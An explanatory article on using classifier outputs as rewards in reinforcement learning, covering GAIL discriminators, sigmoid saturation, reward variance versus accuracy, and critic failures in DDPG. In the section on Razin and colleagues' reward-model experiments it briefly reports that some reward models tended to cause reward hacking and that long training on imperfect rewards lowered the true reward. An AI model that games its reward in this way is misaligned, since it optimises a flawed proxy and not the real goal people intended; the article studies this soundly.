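# Rewards from classifiers in reinforcement learning: what makes them hard to learn from, and how discriminator capacity and smoothing change that

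## How a classifier's output becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that makes decisions) learns by acting, receiving a number called the reward, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. In chess, the reward can come directly from the rules, with a win counting as 1. Most practical tasks have no such rule. Nobody knows how to write a formula that determines from a camera image whether a cable sits properly in its socket, or from an essay's text whether a reader would find it helpful. Engineers therefore often train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, and use its output as the reward.

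A classifier can separate good behaviour from bad almost without error and still give nearly the same score to everything the agent currently does, which leaves the agent with very little to learn from. Whether this happens depends on how finely the classifier distinguishes between behaviours, how abruptly its score changes, and what formula turns the score into a reward.

### Policy, return and action value

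The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability distribution that a neural network computes. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for robot arms that assemble a computer motherboard or fit a timing belt. The state is what the robot observes at one moment, namely camera images and readings of the arm's position. The action is the next small motion of the gripper. The reward is positive when a classifier detects that the task is complete, and zero otherwise.

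An agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of rewards over an attempt, with later rewards counting for less. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.98 and a reward of 1 for finishing, success at step 50 adds 0.36 to the return and success at step 100 adds 0.13. The action-value function, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q lets a reward at the end of an attempt guide choices near the beginning. Moving a connector towards its socket brings no immediate reward, but it has a higher Q than moving the connector away if it leads to success more often.

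The same vocabulary fits a language model. In *LILO*'s account of training on mathematics questions (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025), the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model itself. The model receives a reward only once the answer is complete. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each token according to its advantage, which is how much better or worse the result was than the model's current average.

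### Four kinds of classifier reward

A success classifier scores states by whether they look like a finished task. The Stanford CS 224R course slides *Learning Rewards* give the example of putting a pencil case behind a notebook. The designer collects images of states where the case is in place and states where it is not, trains a classifier on them, and runs reinforcement learning with the classifier's output as the reward. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) note in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* that a person supplying example outcomes only has to show what the result should look like, without knowing how to reach it as a demonstration would require.

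*PAKT* (2026), a robot-learning paper, is typical of current practice. It uses a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks, including inserting a peg and inserting a memory module. Each classifier takes images from cameras on the robot's wrist and outputs a probability of success. The reward is 1 if that probability exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Some researchers now skip the training and ask a general vision-language model, which handles both images and text, whether the task is done, as in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026).

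A discriminator learns to tell an expert's demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that resembles the expert's. This suits tasks such as running, where the goal is to move in a certain way rather than to reach a final state. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the standard method, known as GAIL. Its discriminator keeps training alongside the agent, so the reward changes as the agent improves.

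Preference reward models learn from comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to grade one. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the model's score for an answer and σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, since only the difference matters. The reward model is thus a classifier of pairs, although during reinforcement learning it scores one answer at a time and the agent receives the raw score r. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe the usual procedure for language models: fit r to a set of human preferences, then train the language model to maximise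 r, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

A pass-or-fail verifier returns 1 or 0 for a complete answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes verifiers that compare a final answer with an answer key, verifiers that run a program against tests, and language models that act as judges. Many verifiers are hand-written programs rather than trained networks, but they still sort outputs into two classes and make the same two kinds of error as any classifier. They can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). For example, a checker that compares strings rejects "0.5" if the reference answer is "1/2". In one audit reported in the survey, four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers that were mathematically equivalent to the reference.

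When no exact checker exists, a trained verifier can provide the reward, but a single pass-or-fail verdict gives no credit for partial success. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) replaces this verdict with a checklist, so an answer that meets two of three requirements gets a reward of 2/3 instead of 0.

### The GAIL training loop

GAIL borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proposed in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator makes samples, such as images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real data. In GAIL, the policy replaces the generator, and the expert's demonstrations replace the real data.

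Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Training starts from a set of demonstrations, an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator to lower its loss on a mixture of expert pairs and the newly recorded pairs.
3. Score each recorded pair with the updated discriminator and convert the score into a reward.
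4. Estimate Q for each pair from the rewards that followed it, and change the policy so that actions with high Q become more probable.

Ho and Ermon took one gradient step on the discriminator per round. They updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in a single update.

The loss in step 2 is the binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for two-class problems:

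L(D) = −E_expert[log D(s, a)] − E_agent[log(1 − D(s, a))].

Here E_expert and E_agent are averages over the expert's pairs and the agent's pairs. An expert pair with D = 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one with D = 0.1 adds about 2.3, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Ho and Ermon's original paper reverses the labels. There, D is the probability that a pair came from the agent, and log D is a cost to minimise. If D is instead the probability that the pair came from the expert, the same quantity becomes a reward of −log(1 − D), the form used in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* by Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues. Other conversions are possible, and the choice affects learning.

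In a GAN, the generator's output goes straight into the discriminator, so the effect of each generator parameter on the score can be calculated. In GAIL, the policy acts through an environment whose workings are unknown, so this effect can't be calculated directly. The policy receives only the value of the score at the points it visits, and must learn by trial and error which actions raise it.

The best possible discriminator has a simple form. Write p_expert and p_agent for how often the expert and the agent visit a given pair. That pair contributes −p_expert log D − p_agent log(1 − D) to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_expert/D = p_agent/(1 − D), and therefore

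D* = p_expert / (p_expert + p_agent).

Goodfellow and colleagues proved the equivalent result for GANs. When the agent's behaviour matches the expert's exactly, the classifier can't tell them apart, so D* is 1/2 everywhere and the loss is log 4, about 1.39. Ho and Ermon showed that when the behaviours differ, training a policy against D* reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In their experiments on simulated walking and running, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, even from few demonstrations. However, it needed a lot of practice in the simulator, about as much as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

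### Logit, decision boundary and saturation

Inside the classifier, the network first computes an unrestricted number z, the logit, and the sigmoid then turns it into a probability, D = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The conversion also runs backwards: z = log D − log(1 − D), the form in which *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) defines it. Putting D* into this expression cancels the denominators and leaves

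z* = log(p_expert / p_agent).

The logit of the best discriminator is therefore the log density ratio, which measures how much more often the expert visits a pair than the agent does. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives the full derivation, and two cases confirm it.

If a pair makes up 3 per cent of the expert's behaviour and 1 per cent of the agent's, then D* = 3/4, and its logit is log(0.75/0.25) = log 3 = 1.10. The log density ratio is also log(3/1) = 1.10.

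Early in training, a clumsy movement might make up 0.01 per cent of the expert's behaviour and 9.99 per cent of the agent's. Then D* = 0.01/10 = 0.001, and its logit is log(0.001/0.999) = −6.91. This equals the log density ratio, log(0.01/9.99).

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the classifier switches from one category to the other. For a discriminator, it normally lies at D = 0.5, where the logit is 0 and the input is equally likely to have come from the expert or the agent. A stricter threshold moves the boundary. *PAKT* uses a threshold of 0.85, which corresponds to a logit of 1.73.

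The sigmoid is almost flat far from the boundary. Raising the logit by one unit from 0 lifts D from 0.50 to 0.73, but the same rise from −6.91, the clumsy movement's logit, lifts D only from 0.001 to 0.0027. Saturation means that the probability is so near 0 or 1 that changes in the input barely affect it. In *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) show this with a discriminator trained to separate two bell-shaped clusters of points. Without constraints, the discriminator learns a sharp boundary with almost no slope across much of the space on either side.

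A classifier's capacity, the range of distinctions it can learn, partly determines how sharp its boundary can become. Capacity depends on the network's size, the inputs and features it receives, and any regularisation (penalties or noise that discourage intricate solutions). GAIL's original discriminator had two hidden layers of 100 units each and took both states and actions as input. The classifiers in PAKT build on an image network with frozen parameters, so they can use only the features that network already extracts.

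The formula for D* assumes unlimited capacity and exact knowledge of both distributions. Real training sets are finite, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned that fully optimising a discriminator on a finite set would make it overfit, fitting quirks of the sample. A large discriminator with ten demonstrations could memorise them and output almost 1 for the demonstrated pairs and almost 0 for everything else, however good the agent had become. Too little capacity causes a different error. A discriminator that received only a robot's speed would give a limp and a smooth stride the same score if they were equally fast.

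### Correct ranking and learnability

Whether a reward ranks behaviour correctly, so that better behaviour gets a higher reward, is a separate question from whether a given agent can learn from it at its current level of skill.

Razin and colleagues define a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Learnability is how quickly a given agent can improve by training on a given reward. It depends heavily on reward variance, the spread of rewards among outputs sampled from the current policy. Suppose a language model tends to produce three answers, one poor, one fair and one good. A reward model that scores them 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 has perfect accuracy but almost no variance. Another that scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 ranks one of the three pairs wrongly, but the standard deviation of its scores is about 400 times larger, and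 training on it moves the language model strongly away from the poor answer. Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 would also widen the spread, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

They proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with a much less accurate one. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible output, and their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with it. They also showed that the same reward model can give clearly different rewards to one language model's outputs and nearly equal rewards to another's. How easily an agent can learn from a reward therefore depends on both the reward and the agent, and can't be established by testing the classifier alone.

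If an agent succeeds at a pass-or-fail task with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which Foster and colleagues call learnability. The variance peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, falls to about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and is zero when it always fails or always succeeds. This affects group relative policy optimisation, a common training method for reasoning models, which samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training, even though the verifier graded all four accurately.

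The robot arms had the same problem, since an untrained policy almost never assembles anything and a completion detector correctly returns zero for nearly all its attempts. Luo and colleagues kept that reward but stored 20 to 30 human demonstrations as training data and let an operator take over the arm to correct it during practice, so the data contained successes from the start. The policies reached near-perfect success rates on almost all the tasks within one to two and a half hours of training.

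## Why a sharp decision boundary gives the agent little to learn from

A discriminator can give nearly the same score to everything the agent does, even while the agent is improving. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains how this happens in GANs, where the generator learns from the discriminator's gradient. Reinforcement learning agents don't use that gradient, so the explanation has to change before it applies to them.

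### The perfect discriminator

Suppose the real data and the generated data have supports (the regions where their samples can fall) separated by a gap of width δ. A discriminator can then output 1 on the real region and within δ/3 of it, output 0 on the generated region and within δ/3 of it, and pass smoothly from 1 to 0 in between. This discriminator has zero loss, but its output changes only in the gap, where no samples fall, so its slope with respect to the input is exactly zero at every real and generated point.

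Arjovsky and Bottou showed that a perfect discriminator can exist even when the regions occupied by real and generated images cross. Realistic images fill only a thin surface in the space of possible images, since most combinations of pixels look like noise. A generator that turns a hundred random numbers into thousands of pixels can also reach only a thin surface. Two such surfaces normally meet as two curves on a sheet of paper do, at crossings that make up a zero share of either one. A discriminator can therefore separate them perfectly however close together they lie. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which training is supposed to reduce, stays at its maximum of log 2 even as the generator gets closer.

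A trained discriminator only approximates the perfect one. If its values and slopes together differ from the perfect discriminator's by less than ε, the gradient that reaches the generator is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. This limit approaches zero as the discriminator approaches the perfect one. To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in under 50 iterations, even against the longest-trained generator, which made very good images. Over 4,000 iterations, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude.

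*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) repeats the experiment in imitation learning, with a simulated humanoid that learns to walk with AMP, an adversarial method. The researchers paused the policy after 0.5, 2 and 5 million samples and retrained the discriminator each time. Its loss fell rapidly, which indicates near-perfect separation even late in training.

Yet humanoids do learn to walk from such discriminators. One possible reason is that in normal training the agent's behaviour keeps changing, so the discriminator never has time to separate it perfectly from the expert's. The same work found that the score of a normally trained discriminator fell, on average, as the researchers moved its inputs further from the expert data, so the score still carried some information about distance.

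### Two routes from reward to policy

A classifier's output can reach the policy by two main routes, and neither passes through the classifier's own slope.

Policy-gradient methods, such as GAIL's original algorithm and group relative policy optimisation, make the sampled actions that received higher rewards more probable. They need only the number that the classifier returned for each action. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains that the resulting estimate is noisy because it ignores how the reward varies near each sample. But the estimate remains valid even if the reward jumps abruptly from one value to another, as *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) explains.

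Some actor-critic methods for continuous actions, such as deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), instead train a second network, the critic, to predict the action value Q(s, a). The policy, called the actor, then shifts its action in whichever direction raises the critic's output. The actor therefore follows the slope of the critic rather than that of the reward function, and the critic has learned from reward values at the points the agent visited.

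*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which reward values contain information that the reward's slope lacks. Let the reward be 1 for any action of 0 or more and 0 for any negative action, and let the policy draw actions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so averaging the slope over any number of samples gives zero. But half the actions succeed, and raising the mean to 0.1 lifts the success rate from 50 to 54 per cent. The true policy gradient is 0.40, and a method that uses only reward values will find it.

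A classifier with no usable slope can therefore be an excellent reward, as long as the agent's samples fall on both sides of the boundary. A policy-gradient agent can't learn from the perfect discriminator because it gives all of the agent's samples the same value.

### The policy gradient as a covariance

A short derivation makes this exact. Take a task with a single action a, a reward r(a), and a policy that chooses a with probability π(a), which depends on the parameters θ. The expected reward is

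J(θ) = Σ π(a) r(a),

where the sum runs over all actions (for continuous actions it becomes an integral). Only π depends on θ, so the gradient is Σ r(a) ∇π(a). Because ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), this equals

∇J = E[r(a) g(a)], with g(a) = ∇log π(a).

Statisticians call g the score function, though it has nothing to do with the classifier's score. It is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a more probable. Its average under the policy is zero: E[g] = Σ ∇π(a), which is the gradient of the total probability, and the total is always 1. Subtracting E[r]E[g] therefore changes nothing, and

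∇J = E[r g] − E[r]E[g] = Cov(r, g).

The policy gradient is the covariance between the reward and the score function. If a classifier gives every sampled action the same reward, that covariance is zero and the agent has nothing to learn from, whether the reward is 0.7 or 0.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Here it gives

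‖∇J‖ ≤ SD(r) × SD(g),

where SD(g) is the square root of E‖g‖². Suppose a discriminator scores all of the agent's samples between 0.001 and 0.003. The standard deviation of those scores can't exceed half their range, so the gradient is at most 0.001 × SD(g), no matter how accurate the discriminator is. In tasks with many steps, Q(s, a) takes the place of r(a) and the same bound holds at each state.

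The bound guarantees a small gradient when the reward spread is small, but the gradient can also be small when the spread is large, because the reward may vary in ways that have little to do with the changes the policy can make.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the policy again draws actions from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and its only parameter is the mean, currently 0. An action succeeds if it is at least 5. The classifier's reward is sigmoid(k(a − 5)), where k sets the steepness of the boundary. As k grows, the reward approaches a hard threshold that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. All these classifiers rank every pair of actions correctly, except for the ties that the hard threshold creates.

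For this policy, the score function is g(a) = a, which has a standard deviation of 1, so the bound equals the reward's standard deviation. Dividing the gradient by that standard deviation gives the correlation between reward and action.

With the hard threshold, the chance of success is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 5, which is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.5 million. The gradient is the height of the normal curve at 5, which is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The table compares the hard threshold with gentler boundaries.

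| Steepness k | Policy gradient | SD of reward | Gradient ÷ SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0105 | 0.0133 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.00065 | 0.0020 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.015 |
| Hard threshold | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0028 |

The gradient for k = 1 is about 7,000 times the gradient for the hard threshold. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation, as many algorithms do, narrows the gap, but the gradients still differ by a factor of about 285 (last column). With k = 1, the reward rises across the whole range of actions the policy samples, so ordinary samples show which way to move. With the hard threshold, almost all of the reward's variance comes from very rare successes.

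Suppose the agent estimates the gradient by averaging r(a) × a over its samples. To bring the typical error of the estimate down to the size of the gradient, it needs about 11 samples when k = 1 and about 3.5 million with the hard threshold. Under the hard threshold, a batch of 1,000 actions has about a 1 in 3,500 chance of containing even one success. In all other batches every reward is 0, so the estimated gradient is also 0, and rescaling the rewards doesn't change that.

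The gentle classifier is less precise, since it gives a reward of 0.27 to an action of 4, which is a failure. Although a sharp boundary harms an agent that is far from it, it can help one that is close. Once the policy's mean has reached 4, about 16 per cent of actions succeed, and the hard threshold gives a gradient of 0.24, compared with 0.18 for the gentle classifier (k = 1).

### Small reward variance in language models

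A language model chooses each token through a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. For such models, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound similar to the one above. For a given prompt, and rewards between −1 and 1,

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 × L × M × SD(r)^(2/3),

where V is the expected reward, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and M is the greatest sensitivity of the network's raw outputs to its parameters.

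The power 2/3 arises because the proof splits the answers by how far their reward is from the average. Answers within a distance c contribute at most 2LMc. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of the rest to SD(r)²/c², so they contribute at most 4LM × SD(r)²/c². Setting c = SD(r)^(2/3) makes both terms proportional to SD(r)^(2/3), and their sum is the bound. Cauchy–Schwarz gives a tighter bound. The score function of such a model has norm at most 2LM, so the gradient has norm at most 2LM × SD(r). For a standard deviation of 0.001, this is 0.002LM, compared with 0.06LM from the published bound.

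Neither bound depends on the average reward, so the gradient for a prompt can vanish even when the model's answers are poor, as long as they are all about equally poor. Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base, and found many in three of the datasets. In NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage, the untrained model often continued the passage instead of answering the question, so almost all its outputs earned the same low reward. Reinforcement learning tended to change the reward less on prompts where the initial spread of rewards was smaller (correlation 0.48). For supervised training on correct answers, the correlation was only 0.05.

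This pattern could also have arisen because a language model has an enormous number of possible answers and reinforcement learning failed to find the good ones. To rule this out, the researchers built classification tasks with so few labels that they could calculate the exact gradient without sampling. They first trained a model to spread its probability over several labels for each input. They then gave one label a reward of 1 and all others −1, and for some inputs the rewarded label was one the model had learned to avoid. On those inputs, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with exact gradients, whereas supervised training succeeded quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/SD(r)², while supervised training needs time proportional to at most log(1/SD(r)). For a standard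 deviation of 0.001, these bounds are a million and about 7, up to constants.

Raising the learning rate doesn't solve the problem. The standard optimiser, Adam, already rescales the gradient, but for a whole batch of prompts at once. A prompt with almost no reward spread therefore still contributes almost nothing compared with the others, and a higher learning rate enlarges every contribution equally. On NarrativeQA, the default settings gave an average training reward of 0.10. Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher all gave lower rewards, as did making the model's choices more random.

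A short phase of supervised training before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.54 by making some good answers probable enough to appear among the samples, much as the human demonstrations did for the robot arms. Even when the supervised phase used 1 per cent of the labelled inputs and 40 per cent of the usual training steps, reinforcement learning reached 96 per cent of the reward that followed a full supervised phase. These experiments used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems. But the bound doesn't depend on model size.

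### Critics that have to fit a step

The problem is worse for a DDPG-style actor-critic agent, because its actor learns only from the critic's slope at the action it chooses. In the one-dimensional example, if the critic has learned the reward perfectly and the actor always chooses 0, that slope is 0.0066 for k = 1, about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ for k = 5, and exactly zero for the hard threshold. The policy-gradient agent had one chance in 3.5 million of sampling a success and learning from it, whereas this actor can't learn even from successes that the critic has already fitted.

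*The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) demonstrated this with a task that looks trivial. The agent starts at 0 on a line, moves up to 0.1 in either direction at each step, and gets a reward of 1 as soon as it steps below 0. A tenth of its actions were random, so it repeatedly reached the reward by chance. Even so, about 1 per cent of 10,000 training runs failed after 100,000 steps.

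In the failed runs, the actor had drifted before finding any reward and ended up always moving right at full speed. Because such an actor never turns back, its true action value is a step function, equal to 1 for an action that immediately crosses below 0 and 0 for any other. The critic fitted this function correctly, but its slope was zero at the actor's own action, so the actor did not change. With the actor fixed, the critic's predictions already matched their targets, so the critic did not change either. When Matheron and colleagues replaced the agent's exploration with perfect behaviour after 20,000 steps, the stuck runs did not recover.

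Although the actor drifted to the right in about half of all runs, the failure rate was only 1 per cent. This is because neural networks usually fit a sudden step imperfectly, as a gradual rise. If the rise reaches the actor's current action, the actor can follow it to the reward. Two changes that relied less on the slope at one point eliminated the failures. The first was to sample 100 actions, compare the critic's values for them, and move the actor towards the best. The second was to use soft actor-critic, an algorithm whose random policy tries a range of actions around its preferred one.

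Even a critic with small prediction errors can have badly wrong slopes. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000a) to a critic changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. In *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) proved that for deterministic policies, the error in the policy gradient is at most a constant times the average error in the critic's slope. The usual training objective measures errors in value, which don't appear in that bound. They therefore used a learned model of the environment to train a critic to match slopes as well as values. Their method learned at least as fast as the methods they compared it with on every simulated control task they tried.

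### Narrow peaks and misleading slopes

A discriminator that has memorised the demonstrations can produce a reward with narrow peaks around them instead of a flat one. *Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2022) gives the example of an expert that always moves at a speed of 2. GAIL's discriminator would give a low reward to an agent that moves at 1.9 but otherwise behaves identically, because the small difference in speed is enough to tell the two apart.

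A narrow reward peak makes the policy gradient small. Suppose the expert's action is 1, the policy draws actions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is exp(−(a − 1)²/(2w²)), a bell-shaped peak of width w. With w = 1, the policy gradient is 0.28. With w = 0.01, it drops to 0.006, because only about 1.5 per cent of the policy's actions fall within 0.03 of the peak.

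An actor that follows the slope of a critic fitted to this narrow peak has almost no slope to follow away from the peak. On the peak's sides, the slope reaches 61, a hundred times the maximum for w = 1, so the actor can overshoot. For example, an actor at 0.99 that moves by 0.01 times the slope will land near 1.6, far beyond the expert's action, where the slope is again almost zero.

Slopes can also point the wrong way. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) reports that, in a small test problem, a discriminator with too many parameters gradually overfitted its training data and gave arbitrary rewards in parts of the space, where an agent would follow quirks of the training set. A critic can introduce such errors even when the reward is correct. Matheron and colleagues magnified the critic from one of their failed runs and found small bumps in a region that had looked flat. The actor's action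 was at the top of one bump, with a valley between it and the reward, so every small step towards the reward lowered the predicted value.

Arjovsky and Bottou found a related instability in GANs whose generator is trained to minimise −log D, a loss meant to avoid the flat region. Its gradient contains the slope of D divided by D. Near a perfect discriminator both are almost zero, so a tiny error in either can produce a huge ratio of either sign. They proved that if the errors are independent random noise, the updates follow a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that using more samples doesn't reduce the spread of the average. In their experiments, the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the images much worse.

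Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) point out in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the critic in actor-critic imitation learning has difficulty representing sharp changes in reward. Without a limit on how fast the reward can change, these changes can also grow as they pass into the action values.

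## Checking whether an agent can learn from a given classifier

A short test before training can show whether the current agent is able to learn from a classifier's unmodified reward. The test needs the agent's own outputs, because a benchmark contains outputs from other systems.

### A test on the agent's own outputs

The steps below follow the method Razin and colleagues used in 2025 to compare reward models for language models. They suit any agent that can attempt the same task several times.

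1. Draw a few hundred tasks from the training set and let the current policy attempt each one several times. Razin and colleagues used 500 prompts with 10 answers each.
2. Score every attempt in the form the agent will receive during training, whether that is a probability, a logit or a 0 or 1.
3. Subtract the mean of all the scores and divide by their standard deviation, which puts different classifiers on one scale.
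4. Compute the variance of the scores within each task, and average it over the tasks.
5. Ask people, or a judge more reliable than the classifier, which of two attempts at the same task is better. Count how often the classifier agrees.

Because step 3 makes the total variance 1, the figure from step 4 is the share of the variance that comes from differences between attempts at the same task. The rest comes from differences between the tasks' averages. The agent can learn which attempts to prefer only from the within-task share. If a classifier gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one, its scores vary widely overall, but their within-task variance is zero.

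Some of the reward variance within a task may be noise that the policy can't influence. In *p1* (2026), a policy writes a system prompt, which gives a language model standing instructions, and the model then answers a question. The reward varies both between system prompts and between answers to the same prompt, so the researchers subtracted the variance between answers to the same prompt from the total. Across ten competition mathematics problems, the gain in training reward rose linearly with the remaining variance.

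### Theorems on variance and training time

Razin and colleagues proved a lower limit on training time for any language model that chooses its tokens through a softmax. To raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, training needs at least

C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is the one at the start of training. The factor C depends on the size of the gain, the length of the answers, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the network's sensitivity to its parameters. The limit holds for the true reward as well as for the reward used in training. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

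The small initial gradient alone doesn't prove this, because the gradient could grow quickly once training starts. Assuming exact gradients and very small steps, Razin and colleagues showed that the higher derivatives of the expected reward also shrink with the variance, which rules out such rapid growth. *MMR1* (2025) shows that the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. The proportionality factor again depends on the model, so neither result gives practitioners a threshold to aim for.

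A perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow. The proof uses a reward model that gives every answer a score between 0 and 1/T, in the correct order. The standard deviation of the scores can't exceed 1/T, and for a policy with a separate parameter for each answer, the training time grows at least in proportion to T. A second reward model gives 1 to a single good answer and tiny scores, in the wrong order, to all others. With 1,000 possible answers, it may rank only 0.2 per cent of pairs correctly, but training with it takes time at most proportional to 1/q, where q is the good answer's starting probability.

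A similar construction shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose answers A and B are both good, but one reward model rewards only A and another rewards only B. A policy that often produces A and almost never B learns quickly from the first model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often produces B and almost never A, even if both policies start with the same true reward.

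These results concern policy gradient training. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters there, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### Seven rewards for one language model

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on several rewards. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement to define the true reward. They then trained five new reward models on pairs of answers that ArmoRM had ranked. Each used a different mix of pairs from Pythia itself and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers.

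A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This kept the ranking of answers to each prompt perfect but removed most of the spread in scores on those prompts.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
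| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, reduced spread | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with reduced variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.982 with the gain in the training reward and at 0.834 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy on Pythia's own answers correlated at −0.283 with the gain in the true reward. The negative sign is largely due to the choice of models, since one of the six was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Six models are also too few to estimate the coefficients precisely.

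The table shows that benchmark accuracy can be misleading. Among the five trained models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was the most accurate on UltraFeedback answers, but it was the least accurate on Pythia's answers and had the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues found that agents learned poorly from models with this profile, which also tended to cause reward hacking.

During the first two passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But with longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

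High variance can't make up for poor accuracy either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. One of these, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but those gains didn't carry over to the true reward because it was inaccurate. The best reward model differed between language models. In the Pythia experiment, an average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in true reward better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.940.

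Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't solve the problem of low variance. It amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate, and in preliminary tests it didn't change the results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) instead trains a classifier to predict a cost for unsafe behaviour, using a loss that favours a wide spread of predicted costs. The paper argues that a wider spread raises the upper limit on the policy gradient. A higher limit allows a larger gradient but doesn't guarantee one.

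### Which ranking errors slow learning

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) showed that some errors have almost no effect on training and others speed it up.

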